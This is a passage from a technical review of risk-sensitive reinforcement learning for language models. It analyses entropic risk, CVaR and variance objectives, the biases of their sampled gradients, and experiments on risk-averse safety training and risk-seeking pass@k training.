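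Risk attitude can also change how quickly training makes progress. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this by training a policy, without a KL penalty, to choose among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action earns 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated around another that earns 0.6. The policy settled at 0.6 when trained on the mean reward or with β below 4, and reached 1.0 with β of 4 or more.

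The starting point that Jiang and colleagues call a local optimum isn't truly one if the policy can set each action's probability separately, as in their theoretical analysis, because moving probability to the best action always raises the mean reward. But the gradient for that action is proportional to its current probability, so progress can be extremely slow when that probability is very small. They also prove that an ordinary gradient step can lower the best action's probability when another action with an above-average reward gains probability faster. For any given starting policy, a large enough β prevents this, but raising β further eventually makes each step smaller.

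## How biased are sampled gradients of risk objectives?

Trainers can't observe the exact gradient of a risk objective, so they estimate it from a few sampled responses. Noise in the estimate differs from batch to batch and mostly cancels over many updates, but bias, the gap between the average estimate and the true gradient, does not. Training on a biased estimate therefore optimizes a different objective from the stated one. The ordinary policy gradient is unbiased even with a single sample because its objective is an average of rewards, but for most risk measures a single-sample gradient estimate is biased.

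### Two samples for a variance

The variance of the return R has the gradient

∇Var(R) = ∇E[R²] − 2 E[R] ∇E[R]

A single episode gives unbiased estimates of ∇E[R²] and ∇E[R], namely R²∇log π and R∇log π, where ∇log π is summed over the episode's actions. The product E[R]∇E[R] is harder to estimate, because multiplying two estimates gives the right average only if they are independent. If a trainer uses the same R for both factors, the estimate of the variance gradient, ∇E[R²] − 2E[R]∇E[R], becomes R²∇log π − 2R²∇log π = −R²∇log π. Its average is −∇E[R²], so a penalty on variance would turn into a bonus for large squared returns.

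An unbiased estimate therefore needs two independent episodes from the same starting state. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) compares the difficulty to estimating a variance from one observation. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem, and it is serious for a learner that can't restart from the same state, such as a trading program in a live market. Discounting makes the problem harder because the gradient of the variance then depends on the gradient of the mean return from every state, not just the first (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, 2014, *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*).

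Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor replace the second episode with a running average m of past returns. With a variance penalty, the updates after each episode are

m ← m + a(R − m)

θ ← θ + b[R − (|β|/2)(R² − 2mR)]∇log π

The step size b shrinks faster than a, so the policy changes slowly enough for m to settle near the current mean return. Such methods work on two timescales. The original version penalizes variance above a set limit, tracks the variance with a second running average, and provably converges to a local optimum. In a portfolio problem with a safe asset and an illiquid one that might default, the policy with a variance limit took less risk and earned less than the policy that maximized the mean.

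Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh use three timescales, updating the critic fastest, the policy more slowly, and the weight on the variance constraint slowest. They estimate the gradient by comparing two simulations of the system, one with the current parameters and one with all of them randomly perturbed. Two simulations are enough for any number of parameters. In a traffic-light problem, their method made costs less variable but higher on average.

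Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, object that such methods are sensitive to the choice of step sizes and that their proofs cover only the limit of infinitely many samples. They remove the product instead, using the identity

z² = max over y of (2zy − y²)

This leads to the formula from the section on variance, in which the score is the maximum over y of E[R − (|β|/2)(R − y)²]. For a fixed y this is a plain average, so one episode gives an unbiased gradient. The algorithm moves y toward the latest return and then updates the policy with the new y. This order reintroduces a small bias because the new y already contains the same episode's return, so the product R × R reappears, multiplied by the step size for y. Using the previous y would avoid this bias, which also vanishes as the step sizes shrink.

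The identity helps only when the penalty is proportional to the variance. *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Dynamic Financial Investment* (2020) points out that with a quadratic penalty, the squared mean remains, and so does the double-sampling problem.

### Several responses to one prompt

Language-model trainers can sample several responses to the same prompt, and methods such as GRPO already do. Two independent responses are enough to estimate the gradient of the reward variance without bias, because the variance is half the average squared difference between their rewards.

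Carelessly substituting the group's average reward for the true mean does little harm here. On average, it shrinks the estimated gradient of the mean by a factor of 1 − 1/N and that of the variance by (1 − 1/N)². With N = 8, this is equivalent to lowering the learning rate slightly and |β| by one eighth. Both changes are the same for every prompt, so rescaling undoes them.

When the grader awards only 0 or 1, no rule applied to a fixed number of graded responses can estimate entropic risk or CVaR without bias. If the pass rate is p, the chance of any particular sequence of m right and N − m wrong answers is pᵐ(1 − p)^(N−m), so the expected value of anything the trainer computes from N graded responses is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The variance, p(1 − p), has degree 2, so an unbiased estimate needs at least two responses. Pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has degree k and needs at least k.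 Entropic risk contains a logarithm and CVaR has a kink, so neither is a polynomial in p. The weights in their gradients can't be estimated without bias either, for the same reason.

Convergence proofs often assume that sampled gradients are unbiased. For example, the analysis in the 2018 survey *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* requires unbiased estimates of both the risk measure and its gradient.

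### An average inside a logarithm

Entropic risk is (1/β) log M, where M is the average of exp(βr) over all the model's responses. The obvious estimate replaces M with M̂, the average over the N sampled responses. Suppose the pass rate is 0.1, β = 4 and N = 8. The true entropic risk is 0.46. The estimate is 0 when all eight responses are wrong, which happens 43% of the time. It is 0.51 when one is right and 0.67 when two are, and its average over all possible samples is 0.32.

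Expanding the logarithm around M shows where the shortfall comes from:

log M̂ ≈ log M + (M̂ − M)/M − (M̂ − M)²/(2M²)

The middle term averages to zero. The average of (M̂ − M)² is the variance of exp(βr) divided by N, so

average estimate ≈ entropic risk − Var(exp(βr)) / (2βNM²)

The bias is of order 1/N. In the example, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.10, but the actual shortfall is 0.14 because eight samples are too few for an accurate approximation. When β is negative, the estimate is too high. In both cases the bias moves the estimate toward the mean, and with N = 1 the estimate equals the mean on average, as it did for Q-learning from single transitions.

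The same error enters the weights of the risk-sensitive version of GRPO. Jiang and colleagues give response i the advantage

(1/β)(exp(βrᵢ)/M̂ − 1)

where the exact gradient has M in the denominator. A lone correct response raises the very average that divides it, so its advantage can never exceed (N − 1)/β, however rare correct responses are.

For a right-or-wrong grader, the average update can be worked out exactly. If k of the N responses are correct, they hold a share

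a = k exp(β) / (k exp(β) + N − k)

of the group's total exponential weight. The average update is then the gradient of the pass rate multiplied by (E[a] − p)/(βp(1 − p)). The exact gradient has the same form, with the true pass rate p in place of k/N. For positive β, a rises steeply at first and then flattens, so chance variation in k lowers its average. At β = 4 the multipliers are as follows.

| Pass rate | Exact multiplier | Average with N = 8 | Average with N = 64 |
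|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.72 | 1.48 | 5.97 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 1.16 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The bias is worst on the hard prompts that a risk-seeking objective is meant to emphasize. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 should get 18 times the multiplier of a prompt at 0.5, but with eight responses it gets about 3 times. The bias is smaller at β = 2, the value Jiang and colleagues recommend. At that setting, with 16 responses and a pass rate of 0.1, the average multiplier is 1.61 instead of 1.95.

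Jiang and colleagues also discard groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draw replacements. This fills the batch with useful prompts, but it doesn't correct the bias. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so the relative weights of easy and hard prompts stay the same.

The most direct correction is to sample more responses. Leaving each response out of its own denominator overcorrects. In the example with a pass rate of 0.1, the other seven responses are all wrong almost half the time, which makes the denominator 1 instead of 6.4. The average multiplier becomes 7.10, more than three times the correct 2.11.

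A trainer could also drop the logarithm and maximize the average of exp(βr), much as Borkar's Q-learning does. That gradient is unbiased, but averaging exponentials over prompts turns the objective into pooled entropic risk. With a right-or-wrong grader, maximizing this is equivalent to maximizing average accuracy, so the objective no longer emphasizes hard prompts.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues describe two other corrections from classical reinforcement learning. One, by Fei and colleagues, removes bias from the regression targets in problems with a fixed number of steps. The other, a smoothing method by Enders and colleagues, fixes the numerical instability of the exponentials but still needs several trajectories for each unbiased estimate. The bound that Jonnalagadda and colleagues propose avoids the logarithm but leaves the gap described earlier.

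The device that worked for variance would work here too, since

log M = min over c of { c + M exp(−c) − 1 }

If the trainer fixes c before sampling, M appears only as a plain average, and one response gives an unbiased gradient for that c. A network could learn a separate c for each prompt. The error would then depend on how well the network adjusts c as the model changes, not on N.

### The CVaR gradient and its baseline

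The gradient of CVaR follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, η − (1/α)E[max(η − R, 0)], which reaches its maximum when η equals the quantile q. At a maximum, a small change in η has no first-order effect, so the gradient can treat η as fixed at q. This gives

∇CVaR = (1/α) E[(R − q) 1{R ≤ q} ∇log π]

where 1{R ≤ q} is 1 for outcomes in the tail and 0 for the rest. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, reached the same formula by differentiating the tail average directly. As the policy changes, the edge of the tail moves too, and the requirement that the tail always contain a fraction α of outcomes determines how far. That movement produces the −q. Their proof assumes continuous returns. For discrete ones they suggest adding a tiny amount of noise, though their own experiment did without it.

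In the ordinary policy gradient any constant can serve as the baseline, because ∇log π averages to zero over all responses. Here the average covers only the worst ones, and over those ∇log π points in the direction that makes tail outcomes more likely. Replacing q with another baseline b adds

((q − b)/α) E[1{R ≤ q} ∇log π]

to the gradient. If b is below q, this extra term encourages bad responses.

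Simply training on the worst responses therefore doesn't optimize CVaR. Suppose returns are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a trainable mean θ, and α = 0.5. Raising θ raises CVaR by the same amount, so the true gradient is 1. Applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst half, with no baseline, gives 1 − 0.80θ on average. When θ is above 1.25, this gradient has the wrong sign and training lowers the mean return. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor use this example to show that the bias can be arbitrarily large. A sign error in their appendix places the reversal at θ below −1.25.

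Subtracting the average reward of the worst half, as a trainer might do by applying GRPO to those responses alone, gives 0.36. The sign is correct, but this rule reinforces responses in the worst half that score above that half's average. The correct formula never reinforces a response in the tail, because R − q is never positive there.

A trainer can still add the same constant to the weights of all responses, inside and outside the tail. This can reduce noise in the gradient estimate without changing the objective, because the constant's contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

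### The extra term from the KL penalty

When the KL penalty is inside the risk measure, the quantity in the tail is the regularized reward G = r − λ log(π/π_ref), which itself changes with the policy. Its gradient is −λ∇log π. In ordinary fine-tuning this contributes nothing, because it averages to zero over all responses. For CVaR only the tail counts, and the gradient that Liu and colleagues derive for their risk-conditioned method has an extra term:

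−(λ/α) E[1{G ≤ η} ∇log π]

Adding this to the main term gives each tail response a weight of (G − η − λ)/α, which effectively moves the baseline from η to η + λ. At λ = 0.04, a response 0.02 below the threshold gets three times the negative weight it would otherwise get, while one 5 below is hardly affected. The formula that Chaudhary and colleagues start from lacks this term, because it assumes rewards that don't depend on the policy.

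### Less than one response in the tail

The quantile q is unknown, so Tamar, Glassner and Mannor estimate it by sorting the N sampled returns and taking the m-th lowest, where m is αN rounded up. They prove that the resulting gradient bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Their convergence guarantee requires N to keep growing during training, though it can grow very slowly, so the guarantee doesn't cover a fixed group size.

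With α = 0.1 and N = 8, the tail should contain 0.8 responses, which rounds up to m = 1. The estimated quantile q is then the lowest of the eight rewards. Only the worst response is in the tail, and its weight, R − q, is zero, so ranking within each prompt always gives a gradient of zero.

Larger groups gradually reduce the bias. For normally distributed rewards with a trainable mean, the average estimate is (m − 1)/(αN) times the true gradient. At α = 0.1, this factor is 0.63 for 16 responses and 0.94 for 64. The bias here is of order 1/N, which is better than the general bound. Noise remains a problem because only about αN responses carry any information.

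Classical experiments could use many more samples. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor trained a policy to play Tetris with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, which puts 50 games in the tail. The policy had a lower average score but a better CVaR, and it avoided the deep gaps that score well if the right piece comes.

With α = 0.01 and 200 games, only one game per update can have a nonzero weight. Training converged more than twice as fast with importance sampling, which makes bad outcomes more common in the simulator and reweights the results to compensate. Text generation has no random transitions to alter, but a trainer could sample from a model that is more prone to bad answers and reweight each response by its relative probability under the two models. These ratios can be extremely uneven for long responses.

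The easier solution is to pool responses across prompts. A batch of 64 prompts with 8 responses each contains 512 responses, of which 51 belong to the worst tenth. Chaudhary and colleagues take their quantile from a whole batch. But pooled risk is a different objective from per-prompt risk.

### A learned threshold

Liu and colleagues use their network's predicted threshold η instead of the sampled quantile, so they don't need to rank responses. Once η is fixed, the objective is a plain average over responses, so even one response per prompt gives an unbiased gradient for that η. The network can also combine evidence from many prompts and earlier batches, which a ranking of eight responses can't do.

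The remaining error, in the threshold η, is much less dangerous than a wrong baseline. In the example with normally distributed returns and α = 0.5, a threshold 0.5 too high gives an average gradient of 1.38 instead of 1, and one 0.5 too low gives 0.62. The sign is always right because the same threshold determines both which responses are in the tail and how much weight they get. With a wrong threshold, the objective is also a lower bound on the true CVaR, so increasing the objective still raises the guaranteed minimum for CVaR.

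For a batch of B prompts with N responses each, Liu and colleagues bound the estimation error by a term of order 1/(BN) plus a term of order 1/B. The second term doesn't shrink as N grows, so reducing it requires more prompts, not more responses per prompt. They also prove that training converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero in a generalized sense. Such a point may be a poor solution, because with a right-or-wrong grader the CVaR gradient can be zero even when the pass rate is low.

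Learning the threshold also doesn't fully remove pooling across prompts. If the network predicts the same η for every prompt, maximizing over η gives exactly the pooled CVaR, whereas predicting the right quantile for each prompt gives per-prompt CVaR. If the network distinguishes prompts only roughly, the objective is something in between, so it depends partly on how well the network fits.

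## Does risk-averse training reduce bad responses?

Even an accurate CVaR gradient can fail to improve a policy, because it is based only on the worst outcomes. If a policy occasionally behaves better, those episodes score well, fall outside the worst fraction α and have no effect on training. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Chow and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that under certain conditions it creates a local optimum that training can't leave.

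### Successes that training ignores

Their main example is a maze in which a guard on the short route to the goal may charge a fee. Each step carries a small penalty. The short route has the best mean return, and a longer route that avoids the guard has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. An agent trained on CVaR learns that standing still is better than risking the fee. It never learns the long route, because CVaR training uses only the worst episodes, and episodes that take the long route are never among them.

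Suppose the agent stands still in 80% of episodes and gets a return of −30, and takes the long route in the other 20% and gets a return of 5. Always taking the long route would raise CVaR from −30 to 5. But the worst 5% of episodes all return −30, so the quantile q is also −30, and every weight R − q in the CVaR gradient is zero.

In a method they call soft risk, Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean, and gradually lower α to its target. In the example, q is 5 at α = 1, so standing still gets a weight of −35 and training moves the agent toward the long route. Progress continues as long as α is higher than the share of episodes in which the agent stands still. The schedule therefore has to be slow enough for failures to become rare before α gets small.

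A low return can also come from difficult conditions, such as a high fee, rather than a bad decision. Greenberg and colleagues add a sampling method that learns which conditions are difficult and generates them more often, which keeps training risk-averse while still using successful episodes. In fine-tuning, the difficult conditions are hard prompts and the bad decisions are bad responses. A training method may improve results on hard prompts without improving the worst responses.

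### Keeping the worst responses in a batch

Safety training often limits average harm, as in Safe RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues object that very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. For example, if 5% of responses have a harm score of 10 and the rest have −1, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the average over the worst 5% is 10.

Their own method adopts the soft-risk schedule but not the extra sampling of difficult conditions. In each round, the model responds to a batch of 128 prompts, and a fixed classifier scores the responses. Training uses all the responses for the first 30 rounds, then discards a growing number of the highest-scoring ones until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains. Each round ends with an ordinary PPO update of the model and its critic on the responses that were kept.

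On movie reviews, training lasted 194 rounds, and the schedule was at its target of α = 0.4 for only the last 10. Over the whole run, training used about 73% of the responses. This schedule is much milder than optimizing CVaR at α = 0.4 throughout.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on three text-completion tasks. In one, the model had to finish a movie review in a positive tone. In the other two, it had to continue Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) or web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without toxic language. The ordinary and risk-averse runs both started from a version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) that had already been fine-tuned on suitable text. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the hardest test prompts, with standard deviations over three training seeds.

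| Task | GPT-2 | After supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −2.61 | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The toxicity results are fairly convincing even with three seeds, because the improvements are about ten and five times their standard errors. The improvement on movie reviews is larger but only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with so few runs.

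Risk-averse training of the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on movie reviews gave −1.11, compared with −1.51 for ordinary training. The test used one seed, and a time limit ended training after 70% of the data. To save memory, Chaudhary and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model, so the KL penalty measured GPT-J's divergence from a much smaller model.

Risk-averse training made the model slightly worse at predicting human writing. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a given text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive movie reviews from the test set. Perplexity doesn't directly measure the quality of the model's own responses. The variety of words in those responses barely changed.

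### Hard prompts or bad responses?

The hardest movie-review prompts in these results are those that score −2.5 or lower before the model adds anything. The reported number is the model's average score on these prompts, not the average of its worst responses to each prompt, so a model could improve on this measure and still occasionally write a very bad response.

The training method also selects responses mostly by their prompt. GPT-2 averages −2.61 on these prompts, close to the score of the prompts themselves, so the reward depends heavily on the text the model has to continue. Suppose half the prompts are hard, with rewards averaging −2, and half are easy, with rewards averaging 2, and rewards within each half are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Hard prompts would then produce 99.9% of the worst 40% of responses in a large batch, and about 80% of all responses to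 hard prompts would fall in that worst 40%. Training on hard prompts alone would use nearly the same data.

Chaudhary and colleagues did not test a baseline that samples hard prompts more often and maximizes the mean. Such training would directly target the number they report and could plausibly achieve much of the improvement. This comparison especially matters for the toxicity tasks, where 30% of the training prompts but 50% of the test prompts were toxic. Concentrating on low-scoring responses partly corrects this mismatch, but so would sampling more toxic prompts.

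Risk-averse training also raised the average score over all test prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J, with one seed each. On movie reviews, lowering the target α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Risk aversion should normally lower the average reward somewhat if both methods have finished training. These gains suggest that ordinary training stopped early, and that the risk-averse models may simply have moved further from the reference model.

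The KL penalty may not have kept the two methods equally close to the reference model. Both adjusted λ to reach the same target divergence, but so slowly that λ could change by at most a factor of 1.6 during the movie-review run. The risk-averse method also measured divergence only on the responses it kept. Comparing the two methods at equal divergence on the same prompts would show whether risk aversion itself helped.

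These experiments show little sign of blindness to success. Shortening the initial period without risk aversion from 30 rounds to 1 changed the average movie-review reward from 1.57 to 1.62. Both runs still lowered α gradually, so the result doesn't show what would happen without a schedule.

### One model with an adjustable risk level

To measure the worst responses directly, Liu and colleagues sample 64 responses to each test prompt, average the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α, and then average over prompts. They also train a model that takes α as an input, so the same model could be used with a low α for a medical service and a higher one for a creative-writing tool.

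The original weights of the model stay fixed. Training adds five small sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and a small network turns α into five mixing weights that sum to 1:

weights at α = original weights + Σ mixing weightₖ(α) × adjustmentₖ

For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time of one fixed-risk model. Applying the adjustments only to the output layer worked almost as well. Stating α in the prompt and training the model to respond to it worked less well.

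Each training step uses 8 prompts with 32 responses each, and the risk levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Liu and colleagues prove that a measure of distance from a stationary point shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. They also prove a result about risk levels between those used in training. If the model comes within ε of the best attainable CVaR at every training level, then at any level in between it comes within

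ε + 2Lh

where h is the largest gap between neighboring training levels. The constant L is at least the range of the regularized rewards divided by the lowest training level. With h = 0.2 and a lowest level of 0.1, the term 2Lh is at least four times the whole range of rewards. No two CVaR values can differ by more than that range, so the bound guarantees nothing for the levels they used. Interpolation worked much better in their experiments. Training only at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 lowered the safety scores at intermediate levels by at most 0.05.

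The next table gives results for Pythia-70M at two risk levels not used in training. The safety task scores responses to potentially harmful requests, and the other two are versions of the movie-review and RealToxicityPrompts tasks. Sentiment scores are probabilities that a review is positive, and toxicity scores are minus the probability that a text is toxic. The models with a single training risk level were trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

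| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
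| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The adjustable model nearly matches separate models trained for each test level. Liu and colleagues also used another language model, Gemma 4, to judge the responses, which makes it less likely that the models only learned to score well on the classifiers used in training. In these comparisons, the separate models won 49% to 56% of the time, so they may be slightly better.

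For safety and toxicity, however, developers could use the most cautious model, trained at α = 0.1, instead of the adjustable one and lose almost nothing on these measures. It comes within 0.06 of the adjustable model on safety and 0.003 on toxicity. It also beats the model trained at 0.9 at every level tested, even when the measure covers 80% of responses. Only sentiment, the third task, shows a clear trade-off, with the cautious model scoring 0.79 over the worst 80% of responses and the adjustable one 0.90.

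The experiments have no baseline trained on the ordinary mean, so they don't directly show what risk aversion adds. The closest substitute is the model trained at α = 0.9. The experiments also don't test very rare failures. The smallest fraction tested is the worst tenth, whereas Liu and colleagues note that risk studies in the energy industry often use fractions from 0.1 down to 0.01. If a model gives a disastrous response once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 64 responses has only a 6% chance of including one.

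### Problems with the reported numbers

Some of the published scores can't be correct as described. The average over the worst 80% of responses combines the average over the worst 60% with the average over the next 20%. For the sentiment model trained at α = 0.9, Liu and colleagues report 0.89 for the worst 80% and 0.69 for the worst 60%. The next 20% would therefore have to average

(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69) / 0.2 = 1.49

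But each sentiment score is a probability and can't exceed 1. The toxicity scores for the model trained at α = 0.9 are also impossible, because they imply that some responses had a negative probability of being toxic.

Liu and colleagues repeat the Pythia-70M experiments on Pythia-2.8B, which is about 40 times as large. For the untrained model, the untrained model with a risk instruction in its prompt, and the five models trained at a single level, each of the 84 scores equals the Pythia-70M score plus a constant, which is 0.05 for safety, 0.01 for sentiment and 0.005 for toxicity. The corresponding safety scores for Llama-3.1-8B are 0.11 to 0.13 higher than those for Pythia-70M. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, and Liu and colleagues don't explain it. The results for the larger models therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation, and the sizes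 of the effects remain uncertain until someone reproduces them.

### Why would the risk level matter?

The differences between risk levels, if real, still need an explanation. Liu and colleagues put the KL penalty inside a per-prompt CVaR, so a fully trained model that could represent any policy would behave the same at every α. Only the adjustable model tests this prediction, because the models trained at a single risk level use Chaudhary and colleagues' method, which selects responses by their raw rewards.

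Liu and colleagues varied the adjustable model's input α and always measured the worst fifth of its responses. Its safety score fell from 8.55 at α = 0.16 to 7.12 at 0.34 and 6.12 at 0.46, and its sentiment score fell from 0.66 to 0.50 over the same range. In one of their examples, a user asked how to poison a boss, and the response at α = 0.2 scored 4.53 while the one at 0.8 scored −2.29. Both responses began with a refusal, but the second went on to say that anyone trying to make a lethal poison should have professional supervision.

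Unfinished training is probably the main reason for such differences. With λ = 0.05, training is likely to stop long before the KL term offsets the differences in reward, so a low α still focuses training on the lowest-scoring responses. The sentiment scores also look far from the optimum. If the reference model's rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst fifth of the optimal model's responses would average 0.87, but the adjustable model scored 0.67.

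Another possible cause is that all prompts share the same small adjustments, which may keep the model from reaching the optimum for every prompt at once. One experiment provides indirect evidence by comparing models with one and five sets of adjustments. With one set, the mixing weight is always 1, so the model can't respond to α. Its safety score over the worst fifth of responses was 7.34, compared with 8.54 for the model with five sets. Liu and colleagues conclude that one set is too few to cover different risk levels. But the model with five sets also has five times as many added parameters, and it scored better over the worst 80% of responses too, by 9.19 to 8.68. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra capacity rather than the ability to respond to α.

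Another possible cause is the network that predicts the CVaR threshold η. It receives only the average of the embeddings (numerical representations) of the words in a prompt, so it can't use word order. If it can't tell easy prompts from hard ones, the objective becomes partly pooled. The training samples also include only each model's most likely next tokens, those that together have 90% of the probability, but the proof that α doesn't matter assumes sampling from the whole distribution.

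The published results can't separate these causes, because Liu and colleagues use one value of λ and report only raw rewards, without each model's KL divergence from the reference model. Repeating the experiment with longer training and a larger λ would help separate them. The differences between risk levels should shrink as the model approaches its optimum if unfinished training is responsible, but some should remain if the cause is the model's limited capacity.

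## Does risk-seeking training find more correct answers?

When a program can check answers, a developer can let a model try a problem many times and keep a solution that passes, so only one attempt needs to succeed. Ordinary training doesn't always make that more likely. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO raised its average accuracy on mathematics problems (pass@1) from 9.9% to 11.8%, but lowered its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 32 attempts (pass@32) from 27.9% to 21.0%. They proposed risk-seeking training as a remedy.

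### One function of the pass rate

With right-or-wrong grading, any risk measure computed separately for each prompt is a function f(p) of the pass rate p. Its gradient is f′(p) times the gradient of p, so every increasing f pushes the model in the same direction on a given prompt. Risk attitude changes only how much each prompt counts in the batch gradient.

| Objective | f(p) | Slope f′(p) | Slope at p = 0.05 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.95 |
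|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic risk, β = 2 | ½ log(1 − p + pe²) | 1/(2p + 0.31) | 2.42 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Entropic risk, β = −2 | −½ log(1 − p + pe⁻²) | 1/(2.31 − 2p) | 0.45 | 0.76 | 2.42 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/0.2) | 5 if p > 0.8, 0 if p < 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| pass@8 | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 8(1 − p)⁷ | 5.59 | 0.06 | 0.000000006 |
| Log pass rate | log p | 1/p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
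| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since a trainer can rescale the learning rate. Risk-seeking objectives shift weight toward hard prompts and risk-averse ones toward easy prompts. CVaR at α = 0.2 gives no weight to prompts with a pass rate below 0.8, while pass@8 gives almost none to prompts the model already solves half the time.

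Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that if the model is expressive enough, all increasing functions f have the same optimum, a model that is always right. (With a KL penalty, their optima can differ.) They compare choosing f to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task, and see no general reason to prefer any f over p itself.

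The slope of entropic risk with respect to the pass rate p is 1/(β(p + c)), where c = 1/(exp(β) − 1). Apart from a constant factor, entropic risk therefore weights prompts as log p would if every pass rate were higher by c. At β = 2, c is 0.16, so prompts with pass rates of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same weight, whereas log p gives the harder one ten times as much. As β grows, c approaches zero, and Sun and colleagues prove that the entropic gradient, multiplied by β, approaches the gradient of log p.

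### The objective behind GRPO's normalization

In very large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is then √(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht show that such weights, usually justified as a way to reduce noise, also change the objective. Dividing by the variance instead would make the objective the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

GRPO's slope is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises on both sides, so GRPO is in effect risk-seeking on prompts with pass rates below one half and risk-averse on those above. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the extra weight on very easy prompts may contribute to the loss of pass@k after GRPO training. The weighting is much flatter in small groups. With eight responses per prompt, the average multiplier is 2.6 for a prompt with a 1% pass rate and 1.9 for one with a 50% pass rate,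 compared with 10 and 2 in large groups.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes maximizing log p, with a method called MaxRL. The argument is that supervised learning maximizes the log-probability of the correct label, and would do the same here if the trainer could differentiate through the sampled reasoning. The logarithm also has a useful expansion:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

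The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the gradient of log p equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Maximizing the mean uses only the first term.

The complete sum has no unbiased estimate from N graded responses, but the first N terms do. To estimate them, the trainer averages ∇log π over the correct responses and skips the prompt if there are none. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline, so its advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by that mean. This leaves N − 1 terms. Sampling more responses therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. With 16 responses, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets a weight of about 14, compared with 100 under log p.

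Sun and colleagues object to the analogy with supervised learning because the classical argument for maximum likelihood assumes a fixed source of data, whereas here the model generates its own training data and changes as it learns. In their view, the choice of f expresses a risk preference, and no single choice is best for every purpose.

### Escaping a mediocre answer

With graded rewards, risk attitude can also change the direction of the update on a single prompt. In the 100-action experiment by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, only policies with a β of 4 or more found the best action. An example with three actions shows how this happens. Suppose the actions have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. The policy stores a score for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its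 score. A gradient step changes each action's score by the learning rate times the action's probability times its advantage.

| β | Relative change in the best action's probability after one step, learning rate 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | −3.1% |
| 2 | −1.2% |
| 4 | +0.3% |
| 12 | +8.6% |
| 40 | +4.6% |

The average reward is 0.55, so when training maximizes the mean, the action worth 0.6 gets a small positive advantage. The policy chooses this action so often that its score rises ten times as much as the best action's, and the best action loses probability. A higher β raises the reward an action needs for a positive advantage. Jiang and colleagues prove that every inferior action has a negative advantage once β exceeds log(1/π)/Δ, where π is the best action's probability and Δ is its lead over the second-best reward. That threshold is 11.5 in this example, although a β of 4 is already enough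 to make the 0.6 action's advantage negative. Very large values of β slow learning because the best action's advantage can't exceed (1/π − 1)/β.

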